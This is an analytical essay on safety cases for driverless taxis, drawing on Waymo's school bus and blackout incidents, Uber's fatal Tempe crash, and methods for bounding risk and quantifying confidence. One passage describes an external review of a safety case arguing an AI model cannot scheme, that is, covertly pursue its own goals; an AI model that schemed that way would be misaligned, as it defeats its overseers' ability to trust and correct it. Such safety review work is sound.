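Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. The Austin school district listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The request matched one of the York guidance's four responses to a known gap, which is to restrict the operation until the doubt is settled.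 Waymo declined, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

The recall changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. In its report, Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but nothing about remote assistance. So when a car passed a bus in January, relying on what a remote assistant told it, the fault described in the recall may not have returned. The same visible failure can have more than one cause, and a repair may address only one of them.

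Whether the repair worked is still in dispute. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB was still investigating in November.

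### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some signals were dark from noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they needed outside help, which some news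 reports misreported as 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo says that not all of the stops were related to dark signals.

The example of the taxi company with 200 cars can help explain why the trouble came so suddenly. Suppose five assistants are on duty and each request takes a minute. On an ordinary day the taxis together send about 33 requests an hour, for unrelated reasons such as a wardrobe in the bus lane or a marching band across the city. These requests take up about half of one assistant's time on average, and the chance that more than five are open at any given moment is only about 1 in 40,000.

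Now suppose the power fails, and each moving taxi reaches a dark signal every three minutes and requests confirmation at one in five of them, or once every 15 minutes. The 200 taxis together send about 13 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only five. The queue grows until only 75 taxis are moving, which is few enough to send five requests a minute. The other 125 are waiting, for an average of 25 minutes each.

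The assistants and the software perform as well as before, but the requests now share a cause instead of arising separately. If the taxis requested help at one dark signal in 20, they would send about three requests a minute and the assistants could keep up. A threshold like this, above which the assistants fall behind, would explain why Waymo's cars coped for hours before running into trouble, although night also fell at about 5 p.m. and may have made the junctions harder to judge.

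Waiting cars can also block each other. Smith, a law professor, noted pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith also speculated that Waymo had no good way to sort and assign requests once they exceeded its capacity.

#### What the city saw

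The stopped cars were in the way when emergency services were unusually busy. The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day, and the emergency line about 40% more, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. Reports about driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new bookings didn't remove the cars that were already stuck.

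The power cut made the cars stop and increased the harm each stopped car could do. It also cut power at Waymo's own facilities, which is why the company had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. An analyst who multiplied the usual rate of stoppages by the usual harm from a stoppage would have misjudged both the rate and the harm.

#### Which premise failed

The premise that failed was that an assistant answers promptly, which had been true on ordinary days and, Waymo says, even in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software could cope when traffic lights lost power.

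Neither a test of one car at one dark signal nor a review of ordinary call logs would have found this. But Waymo could have found it with a short calculation, using estimates of the number of cars, how often each would ask for help in a blackout, and how quickly the assistants answer. Waymo also had a warning about the hotline in June 2025, when city dispatchers made five calls, 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Of the three incidents, this one is the clearest case of uncertainty that was large and could have been resolved.

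Waymo blames a "concentrated spike" in requests and says the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars, and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as problems began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

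Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region don't need to contact an assistant at dark signals, its product director told city officials (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This deals with the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, when the streets are most disorderly. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without the check. By the 3/*p* rule, if none of them led to a crash, the crash rate is probably below one in 2,300 crossings. That isn't very low for a fleet that may cross thousands of dark signals in a day, and assistants had confirmed an unknown number of the 7,000.

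### A fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo in which Uber was testing its own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* places the crash at 9:58 p.m. on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing with her bicycle, away from any marked crossing. The car had one safety driver, who was at the wheel.

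The NTSB found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. At 40 miles an hour, the car would travel 100 metres in that time, far more than it needed to stop. But Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings, and the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change restarted its tracking of her, according to *Blind Spot*, so it didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. It did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

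Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber's engineers wanted to avoid violent stops on false alarms, so they had programmed the software to hold back any braking for one second and leave the emergency to the safety driver. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes this "action suppression". If good brakes slow a car by about 7 metres per second every second, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed at impact from 40 miles an hour to about 10, but full braking a second later would have reduced it only to about 37.

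The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device and began to brake only after the car had hit Herzberg. Accounts differ on whether the software's alert came at the beginning or the end of the last second before impact. Drivers in experiments take 2.7 seconds on average to take over, so the alert was too late in either case, and only a driver who was already watching the road could have helped.

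Uber's arrangement therefore depended on the safety driver acting whenever the software didn't. The engineers relied on this when they held back the braking. But the software gave the driver little reason to stay alert, because the car had completed 72 routine trips on the test route, as Green points out in *Death By Uber 4*. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. Its testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

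The failures compounded in two senses, because they were dependent and they also interacted. The one-second delay is harmless if the driver is attentive, and an inattentive driver is harmless if the software brakes in time.

Unlike the blackout, this crash had a cause that analysis of one part could have found. A test with a dummy crossing away from a junction would probably have exposed the gap in the software. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But nobody could judge whether the one-second delay was acceptable without knowing how attentive the drivers were.

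The NTSB named the driver as the probable cause and treated Uber's failings as contributing factors. Green finds this inexplicable, because the NTSB itself explained how such routine drives make drivers less vigilant. If inattention is predictable, a safety case has to account for it, whoever is at fault.

Uber made extensive changes to its system after the crash. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and it settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog SF, 2019). The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, and according to Koopman, the NTSB rated the reply unacceptable.

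### How far three incidents go as evidence

For each incident, we can say which parts were involved and how the failure of one made the failure of another more likely or more harmful. This proves that compounding occurs in services of this kind, but not how often, because this section includes only incidents in which parts failed together.

Even without that selection, one event provides very little information about a rate. Waymo got approval for its commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023, about 28 months before the blackout. If the blackout was the only failure of its kind in that time, and such failures occur at random, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one every five months to one every 92 years.

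Koopman notes that Austin's school buses carry cameras that record cars passing them, while Atlanta's reports rely on people who happen to see a violation, so a longer list in Austin doesn't show that the cars behave worse there. The number of violations is also hard to interpret without the number of stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, but has published neither it nor the total number of incidents.

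San Francisco's records are also incomplete. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It counts at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a car, while Waymo knows of two. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give the number of stoppages. Waymo released the number three weeks later but still would not tell city officials how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

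The incidents also do not show that the service is more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer says in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Koopman roughly estimates that they break the law at school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Both could be right, because a service can do well on average and still do badly in particular situations.

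A sceptic could go further and argue that the first two incidents had nothing to do with compounding. In Michigan, an assistant gave a wrong answer, as people sometimes do, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the passing to human error in its headline, although the NTSB had not determined that. The sceptic might say that in San Francisco Waymo simply had too few people answering the phones, a problem any call centre can have.

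Both descriptions are fair, but they leave out why the errors mattered. The assistant's mistake sent a car past the bus because the software had stopped correctly but then proceeded on the basis of one word from the assistant. There were enough assistants until hundreds of cars requested help for the same reason. Whether there were too few also depended on the fleet, so nobody could have established it by studying the assistants alone.

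However, the sceptic is right that both failures were of familiar kinds, and that engineers knew how to look for them. Waymo could have sent its cars false answers or calculated the queue. The incidents are therefore good evidence for the second premise, that uncertainties compound, but weaker evidence for the first, that much of the uncertainty can't be settled before deployment. These tests look more obvious in hindsight than they were, because there are many pairs of parts to test under many adverse conditions, and before December 2025 a blackout was one of many.

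To learn how often the parts fail together, a regulator would also need the cases that ended well. For remote assistance, that means every wrong answer an assistant gave and whether the car followed it. Waymo's call records may contain enough information to work out the rate, but nobody outside the company can do so from a list of citations.

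## How well a safety case survives a wrong premise

When part of San Francisco lost power, the premise that an assistant answers Waymo's cars promptly proved false. A safety case that relied on this premise would have failed that evening, but part of the case would have survived. The cars crossed thousands of dark junctions, which supported the weaker claim that they can drive through a blackout if they don't have to wait for an answer.

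The robustness of a safety case is the degree to which the top claim, or a useful weaker one, survives the discovery that a premise is false. To assess it, a reviewer can take each premise in turn, suppose that it is false, cross out every claim that depends on it, and write down the strongest claim that the remaining evidence supports. For the company with 200 taxis, the results might look like this:

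| If this premise is false | The company can still claim that |
|---|---|
| Assistants answer within ten seconds on busy evenings | The service is acceptably safe with 60 taxis on the road |
| The software copes with heavy rain | The service is acceptably safe in dry weather and light rain |
| The radio link works throughout the area | The service is acceptably safe in districts where engineers have measured the signal |
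| Simulated pedestrians behave like real ones | Nothing about driverless operation, because most of the evidence on collisions comes from the simulator |

This case would survive a mistake about the assistants, the rain or the radio link, but not one about the simulator. The weaker claim also has to be useful. A claim that the taxis are safe while parked in their depot would survive almost any discovery, but the company can't make money from parked taxis.

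Engineers also call systems and learned models robust. A robust taxi stays safe when a part fails or the weather turns bad, and a robust classifier stays correct when its input changes slightly. Neither property guarantees a robust safety case. A company's taxis might really be safer than human drivers, but nearly all the evidence for this might come from one faulty simulator. Discovering the fault would leave the taxis as safe as before, but the company would no longer have an argument for their safety. A bus operator might claim only that its buses injure someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000, and have insurance claims, hospital records and police reports that each support the figure. It could lose any one of these sources and keep its claim, even if its buses are more dangerous than the taxis.

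*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) calls an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Robustness matters when an argument is valid but one of its premises turns out to be false.

### A bound that includes the chance of being wrong

A regulator may approve an aircraft because its maker has argued that fewer than one flight in a billion will have a catastrophic failure. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) ask what risk a passenger runs on the next flight, given that the argument may be wrong.

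Their answer needs three numbers. The claimed limit on the probability of an accident per use is qL. The assessors' confidence that this claim is true is at least pL. If the claim is false, the worst probability of an accident that they consider possible is qH. On the next use, the claim is either true, in which case the probability of an accident is at most qL, or false, in which case it is at most qH. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

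probability of an accident on the next use ≤ pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH.

Assessors may be more confident than pL, but since qL is smaller than qH, extra confidence only lowers the sum.

In the example that Bishop and colleagues give, the claimed rate is one in a billion, confidence is 99%, and the worst rate is one in a thousand:

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001.

The bound is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

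The true accident rate is fixed but unknown, and one in 100,000 is the worst-case average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely the assessors think each one is. Over a million flights, that average corresponds to ten accidents. But the assessors see a 99% chance that the rate is so low that there would almost certainly be none, and a 1% chance that it is high enough to cause up to a thousand. The regulator would ground the aircraft long before the thousandth accident, though by then passengers on the early flights would already have taken the risk.

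For the taxi service, confidence is lower. Four necessary claims at 95% each, with independent doubts, give about 81.5%. With the same claimed rate and worst rate as before, the bound is about 0.185 × 0.001, or 1.9 in 10,000 trips. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Claimed rate | Confidence in the claim | Worst rate if it is false | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
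| 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 81.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |

Cutting either the doubt or the worst rate tenfold makes the bound ten times lower, but making the claimed rate a thousand times better does not visibly change it. A company that spends money on arguing for one in a trillion instead of one in a billion is therefore wasting it, at least as far as its early passengers are concerned.

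### Fallback claims

Bishop and colleagues recommend "fault-tolerant" arguments, in which a weaker claim is ready in case the main one is false. Suppose the taxi company can argue that even if its main claim is wrong, a separate monitor and emergency stop keep the rate below one accident in 100,000 trips. Suppose also that the assessors would be 90% confident in this after learning that the main claim is false. The bound becomes

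0.185 × (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00002,

or about 2 in 100,000, roughly nine times lower than without the fallback.

This calculation supports part of the third premise, that compounded uncertainty makes a safety case less robust. With 99% confidence and the same fallback, the conventional system would still have the better bound, about 1 in 900,000. But the taxi service's bound with a fallback is within a factor of two of the conventional system's bound without one. A company that expects part of its case to be wrong can therefore use a fallback to regain much of the robustness lost to compounding.

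The 90% is harder to justify than it looks because it is confidence in the fallback after the main claim has failed. If the main claim failed because glare blinds the cameras, and the monitor uses the same cameras, the assessors should have much less confidence in the monitor. If that confidence falls to 50%, the bound rises to about 9 in 100,000.

A monitor that can overrule the driving network and switch to a simple fallback supports this kind of claim. Rushby describes one such design, the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over from a sophisticated one before the system leaves the range the simple controller can handle.

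Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. The procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant. This is difficult at high altitude, and the weather that had caused the autopilot to disconnect made it harder, because the aircraft was in turbulence and cloud. The pilot at the controls misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died.

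A developer can also weaken a claim by making it a comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces, which developers use when they have no reliable standard of correct behaviour. The taxi company might claim that its service injures no more people per mile than ordinary taxis do. If a third of minor crashes go unreported for both kinds of taxi, the comparison still holds, but an absolute claim about the number of crashes would be wrong. Lee and colleagues point out, though, that the older system may never have been formally certified. If it wasn't, matching it is weak evidence that the new one is acceptably safe.

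### Where the confidence and the worst rate could come from

Bishop and colleagues give no data for pL or qH. They want companies and regulators to study how often and how badly accepted safety claims have been wrong.

Such a history would have to be long. If nothing else is known, an industry needs 98 correct claims in a row before anyone can be 99% confident in the next one, but only a handful of companies run driverless taxis. This figure comes from Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has always succeeded. A claim can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If the claimed accident rate is one per billion trips but the true rate is one per million, there is still a 90% chance of no accidents in 100,000 trips. Undetected errors are less serious than this suggests, because the bound depends mainly on badly wrong claims, which show up sooner.

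Ordinary testing can help to limit the worst rate, even with far too few miles to prove a rate of one in a billion. California requires 50,000 driverless test miles, which is 10,000 trips if a trip averages five miles. If the taxis complete them without a serious accident, the 3/*p* rule supports a rate below 3 in 10,000.

However, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the false premise concerns blackouts and no test took place in one, the test miles are little evidence of how bad a blackout could be. A limit from testing is also never certain. Suppose the assessors of the aircraft are 95% confident that the worst rate is one in a thousand, and accept no limit in the remaining 5% of cases. Their bound then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. An accident on every trip is not believable for a taxi that has completed thousands of them, so a sensible bound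 for the taxi would be much lower.

### Independent lines of argument

Arguing for the same claim from two different kinds of evidence can strengthen a case. In an example from *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run but might if something goes wrong. Testing gives them 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the probability that both are misleading is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

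Confidence in a claim therefore tends to fall with each further premise the claim needs, and to rise with each further line of argument that can support it by itself. If the engineers later discover that their tests were worthless, the static analysis still gives them 90% confidence in the claim.

The benefit depends on how much the lines have in common. If testing goes wrong only when the static analysis does too, the combined confidence is no better than the 95% from testing alone. Partial overlap is more typical. Suppose both lines assume that the engineers examined the version of the program that customers will run, and 2 percentage points of the doubt in each come from that assumption. The combined doubt is then about 2.2%, and adding more lines that rely on the same assumption can't bring it below 2%.

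Arguments grouped under one heading may depend on one another. Wagner and Carlan rest the case for a driverless vehicle on three "pillars": the organisation is trustworthy, the vehicle is safe by design, and the company deals with hazards that it discovers in operation. None of these can replace another. Wagner and Carlan say that a reader's trust in the other two depends on the claim about the organisation, so if the company turns out to have hidden bad test results, all three are in doubt.

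Waymo's methods partly overlap. One of them, which Favarò and colleagues describe in the 2023 account, compares how well the software and a computer model of a driver avoid collisions. It covers conflicts in which the Waymo car has to respond to someone else, but not those the car starts, and it gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. If Waymo found a flaw in this method, other methods might still support some of the same claims. Waymo's safety case is therefore probably more robust for some kinds of crash than for others.

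### Searching for defeaters

Rushby calls confirmation bias the main objection to safety cases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. A biased team can collect facts that would be true whether or not the taxis were safe.

Philosophers have proposed ways to measure how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One that Rushby cites compares *a*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, with *b*, its probability if the claim is false:

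(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

The result is 0 for worthless evidence and 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true. Suppose a safe taxi service has a 95% chance of getting through its first month without a complaint about dangerous driving, and an unsafe one has a 90% chance. A month without complaints then scores 0.03. Passing a staged test scores 0.81 if 95% of safe services and 10% of unsafe ones would pass it. A safety case can contain a lot of evidence like the month without complaints and still provide almost no support for its claim.

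*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter way to build safety cases, based on a systematic search for defeaters. Its standard is indefeasibility, which means the developers have considered possible objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Rushby illustrates this with a story from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two and correctly believes it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but it is true only by luck. If this were a safety case, a reviewer would fault her for not checking that the clock was running.

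Philosophers classify defeaters by what they attack. Rebutting defeaters attack the claim, undermining defeaters attack the evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack the step from the evidence to the claim. Rushby doesn't find this classification very useful and cares more that reviewers keep asking "what if this happens?" The developers must then change the case or show why the objection fails, and record both the objection and the answer. Reviewers can go further and build a counter-case, which argues for the opposite claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

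Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to state hidden premises explicitly. A typical case lists the hazards, shows that the design deals with each, and concludes that the system is safe. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the list may be incomplete. Rushby would add the premise "these are the only hazards". The list may still be incomplete, but reviewers now know which premise to challenge, and the company knows where it most needs a fallback.

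Such a search takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's safety case for the claim that an AI model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, then checked its logic together, and then divided among themselves the tasks of weighing the evidence and looking for counterclaims.

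A search for defeaters mainly affects pL in the bound. Confidence should rise with each objection the developers answer and fall with each one they can't. Fallback claims reduce the harm if the search missed something, so a company needs both.

A safety case needs fallbacks most where indefeasibility is least realistic. Rushby says that near-complete insight into a system is credible only if the system and its surroundings are both predictable, as in traditional aircraft. An aircraft needs different control rules for slow flight in thick air and fast flight in thin air. Certifiers consider programs that adapt by themselves too unpredictable, so manufacturers may use as many as 30 separately certified sets of rules instead. A driverless taxi company can't make a city that predictable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore suggests that Assurance 2.0 add a category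 of doubt for outside factors that affect safety but that the developer can't control.

### Waymo's record of counter-arguments

Waymo builds objections into the format of its safety case. Its tables have separate columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. In the last column, the writers must name alternatives to what Waymo did and explain why they rejected them. Favarò and colleagues added the last two columns to combat confirmation bias. Critics say tree-shaped diagrams encourage this bias, and the team admits that the criticism may apply to its tables too.

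For each method of assessment, Waymo argues separately that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the software has met it. This helps make the safety case robust because either argument can fail without the other. If the evidence is faulty, Waymo can repeat the test against the same pass mark. If the pass mark was too lenient, the old results may still meet a stricter one. *Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, adds guidance on judging how well the evidence supports each claim.

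In the taxi company's table, a row for the claim that assistants answer within ten seconds might list "ordinary days only" as a limitation. The counter-argument column might record that the company considered hiring enough assistants for a citywide emergency but decided it cost too much. After a blackout, the managers would know at once which decision to reconsider.

The column lists only objections that Waymo has already rejected, in the words of the people who rejected them, so it misses any objection that nobody at Waymo thought of. Favarò and colleagues published the method but not the safety case itself, so outsiders can't tell whether the entries are thorough or perfunctory.

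### The dispute over numbers

A well-structured argument can still rest on poor evidence. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Goal Structuring Notation shows how an argument fits together but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Some researchers want to fill this gap by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and using those numbers to calculate one for the top claim.

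Their methods mostly belong to three related families. Bayesian networks can represent doubts that depend on each other. Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic both separate how far the evidence supports a claim from how far it leaves the claim plausible, so missing evidence for a claim doesn't count as evidence against it.

One argument for using numbers is that words are ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, where officials understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Calculations can also show which evidence is worth collecting. Rushby used a Bayesian network to combine test results with a formal proof, and found that the value of the tests depended heavily on whether the testers could reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Evidence that the specification was easy to test against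 hardly changed the probability that the software was correct, but it raised the score for how well the evidence distinguishes between correct and incorrect software from 0.49 to 0.76.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques for NASA. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. They found that nine of the twelve gave an implausible result in at least one case.

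In one test, Graydon and Holloway applied a Dempster-Shafer method to an argument covering 21 hazards, with strongly unfavourable evidence about one of them. The method still gave the top claim a support rating of 0.765, compared with 0.801 when that evidence was good. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the rating fell to 0.079.

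A method based on Bayesian networks had the opposite fault and barely reacted. Reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. This error is particularly serious because the calculation hides the failure of a premise on which everything else depends. A third method relied on a questionnaire that asked whether there was information on staff competence, so even a long record of incompetence would count as a yes.

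Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy figures to put into these methods, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* makes the same point. Some methods would be very laborious, such as one that needs at least 51 diagram elements for each item of evidence. Few of the papers explain how to use the result, so a regulator who reads "80% confidence" can't tell whether that is enough.

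They object that advocates of a method have shown only that it can give a sensible answer in the advocates' own example. They don't claim that probability theory is wrong. A method might work well in general and fail only in odd cases, but they say that establishing this would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. They also argue that, even if assessors need some method, an unproven number may be riskier than an unproven opinion because it looks more precise. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a warning. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

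In a December 2025 reply, Bloomfield and Rushby propose calculating confidence only after reviewers have dealt with the defeaters and accepted every step as logically sound. A reviewer would therefore reject the argument with one badly supported hazard before any calculation. They also multiply by confidence in the conditions on which a step depends. In the example with the list of hazards, their method gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. They consider Dempster-Shafer and subjective-logic methods a poor fit because these attempt to combine judgments of the logic, the objections and the strength of the evidence.

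The reply deals with the most absurd results, but problems remain. In the unreachable code example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the tests and the static analysis are diverse and independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95%, so the engineers would have been more confident without the static analysis. The multiplication assumes that confidence drops to zero if independence fails. If independence is the only thing in doubt, confidence should drop only to the 95% from testing, which makes the overall figure about 99%.

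Another of their rules averages confidence over separate hazards, weighted by risk. If confidence is 90%, 95% and 80% for hazards that carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, the average is 90.5%. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system copes with the next hazard, if the weights reflect how often each occurs. Confidence that the system copes with all three is at most 80%, so an assessor who takes 90.5% as that figure will overrate the case.

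Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend multiplying confidence in all the claims as a general rule, because the result is always very low in a large argument. They still multiply in special cases where it is the right calculation. It is right for the taxi company's four claims if the top claim needs all of them and the doubts are independent, so the 81.5% depends on those conditions.

Bishop and colleagues' bound, which Bloomfield and Rushby also use under the name "chain of confidence", passes the kind of test that Graydon and Holloway applied. As confidence in the claim falls to zero, the bound rises to the worst rate, as it should. But its inputs are still judgments, so it is more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a safety case, such as one with and one without a fallback, than for measuring risk.

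### How well reviewers judge

Every method, quantitative or not, depends on people who can recognise a weak argument. There is more evidence about what reviewers think of the methods than about how many flaws the methods help them find.

Graydon and Holloway discuss an experiment in which 31 master's students, split into three groups, judged on a five-point scale how strongly the premises of an argument step supported its conclusion. Each group judged a different kind of step, and later judged the same steps again. The students' two answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point, depending on the kind of step. A formula that the experimenters had fitted to the students' answers was off by about as much. Students may be less consistent than professionals, but even a consistent reviewer can make the same mistake twice. Still, if one person's verdict can move by a whole category, a regulator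 shouldn't make much of the difference between "high" and "very high" confidence.

In a survey about another of the methods, 21 safety experts watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway give this little weight because survey participants tend to be agreeable and these experts had no data on how well the method worked.

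Rushby recommends countering bias with several reviewers who have different points of view. Aviation already requires some independent checking. Its guidelines for the most critical aircraft software set 71 objectives, and someone other than the developers must check that 33 of them are met.

Comparing the findings of separate reviewers also helps estimate how many flaws they missed. Suppose two people read the taxi company's safety case without talking to each other. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so she may have found about half of all the flaws, which would make 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers are likely to miss the subtle flaws.

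The company could test its reviewers more directly by planting 20 flaws in a copy of the safety case and counting how many they find. If they find 14, they probably miss about three in ten real flaws of similar difficulty. But someone has to think of each planted flaw, so the experiment can't measure how often reviewers notice flaws that nobody at the company has imagined.

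## How long a safety case stays valid

Even reviewers who find every flaw in a safety case can vouch for it only as it stood when they read it. If the taxi company expands its fleet from 200 taxis to 1,000 but keeps five assistants on duty, the premise that assistants answer within ten seconds becomes false, even though the original argument had no mistakes.

A safety case can be durable, meaning that it stays valid for a long time, without being robust. The argument for a dam might rest entirely on one survey of the rock beneath it. If the survey was wrong, the argument fails, but rock that was sound last year will almost certainly be sound next year. The taxi company's case might have a fallback for every premise, which makes it robust, and still need repair every month.

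### What expires, and how fast

For the taxi service, the main causes of expiry might look like this:

| Premise about | What can make it false | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | A new release | Weeks |
| Remote assistants | Fleet growth, resignations, loss of practice | Months |
| Road users | Familiarity with driverless cars | Months to years |
| Streets | Roadworks, a new cycle lane, a new school | Days to years |
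| Traffic law | New legislation | Years |
| Brakes and radio link | A new supplier, wear | Years |

Fleets can grow quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026, so 37% of those miles were driven in the preceding six months. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold growth in a fleet to turn more quirks into problems. A company with ten cars mostly has to keep them from hitting things, but a company with a hundred also has to deal with wet concrete, towed vehicles and passengers who get out in dangerous places.

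Some changes are outside the company's control. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another firm's language model, which that firm may update without notice. If the taxi office used such a model to summarise each call for the assistant, the summaries could get worse overnight even if the company had released nothing.

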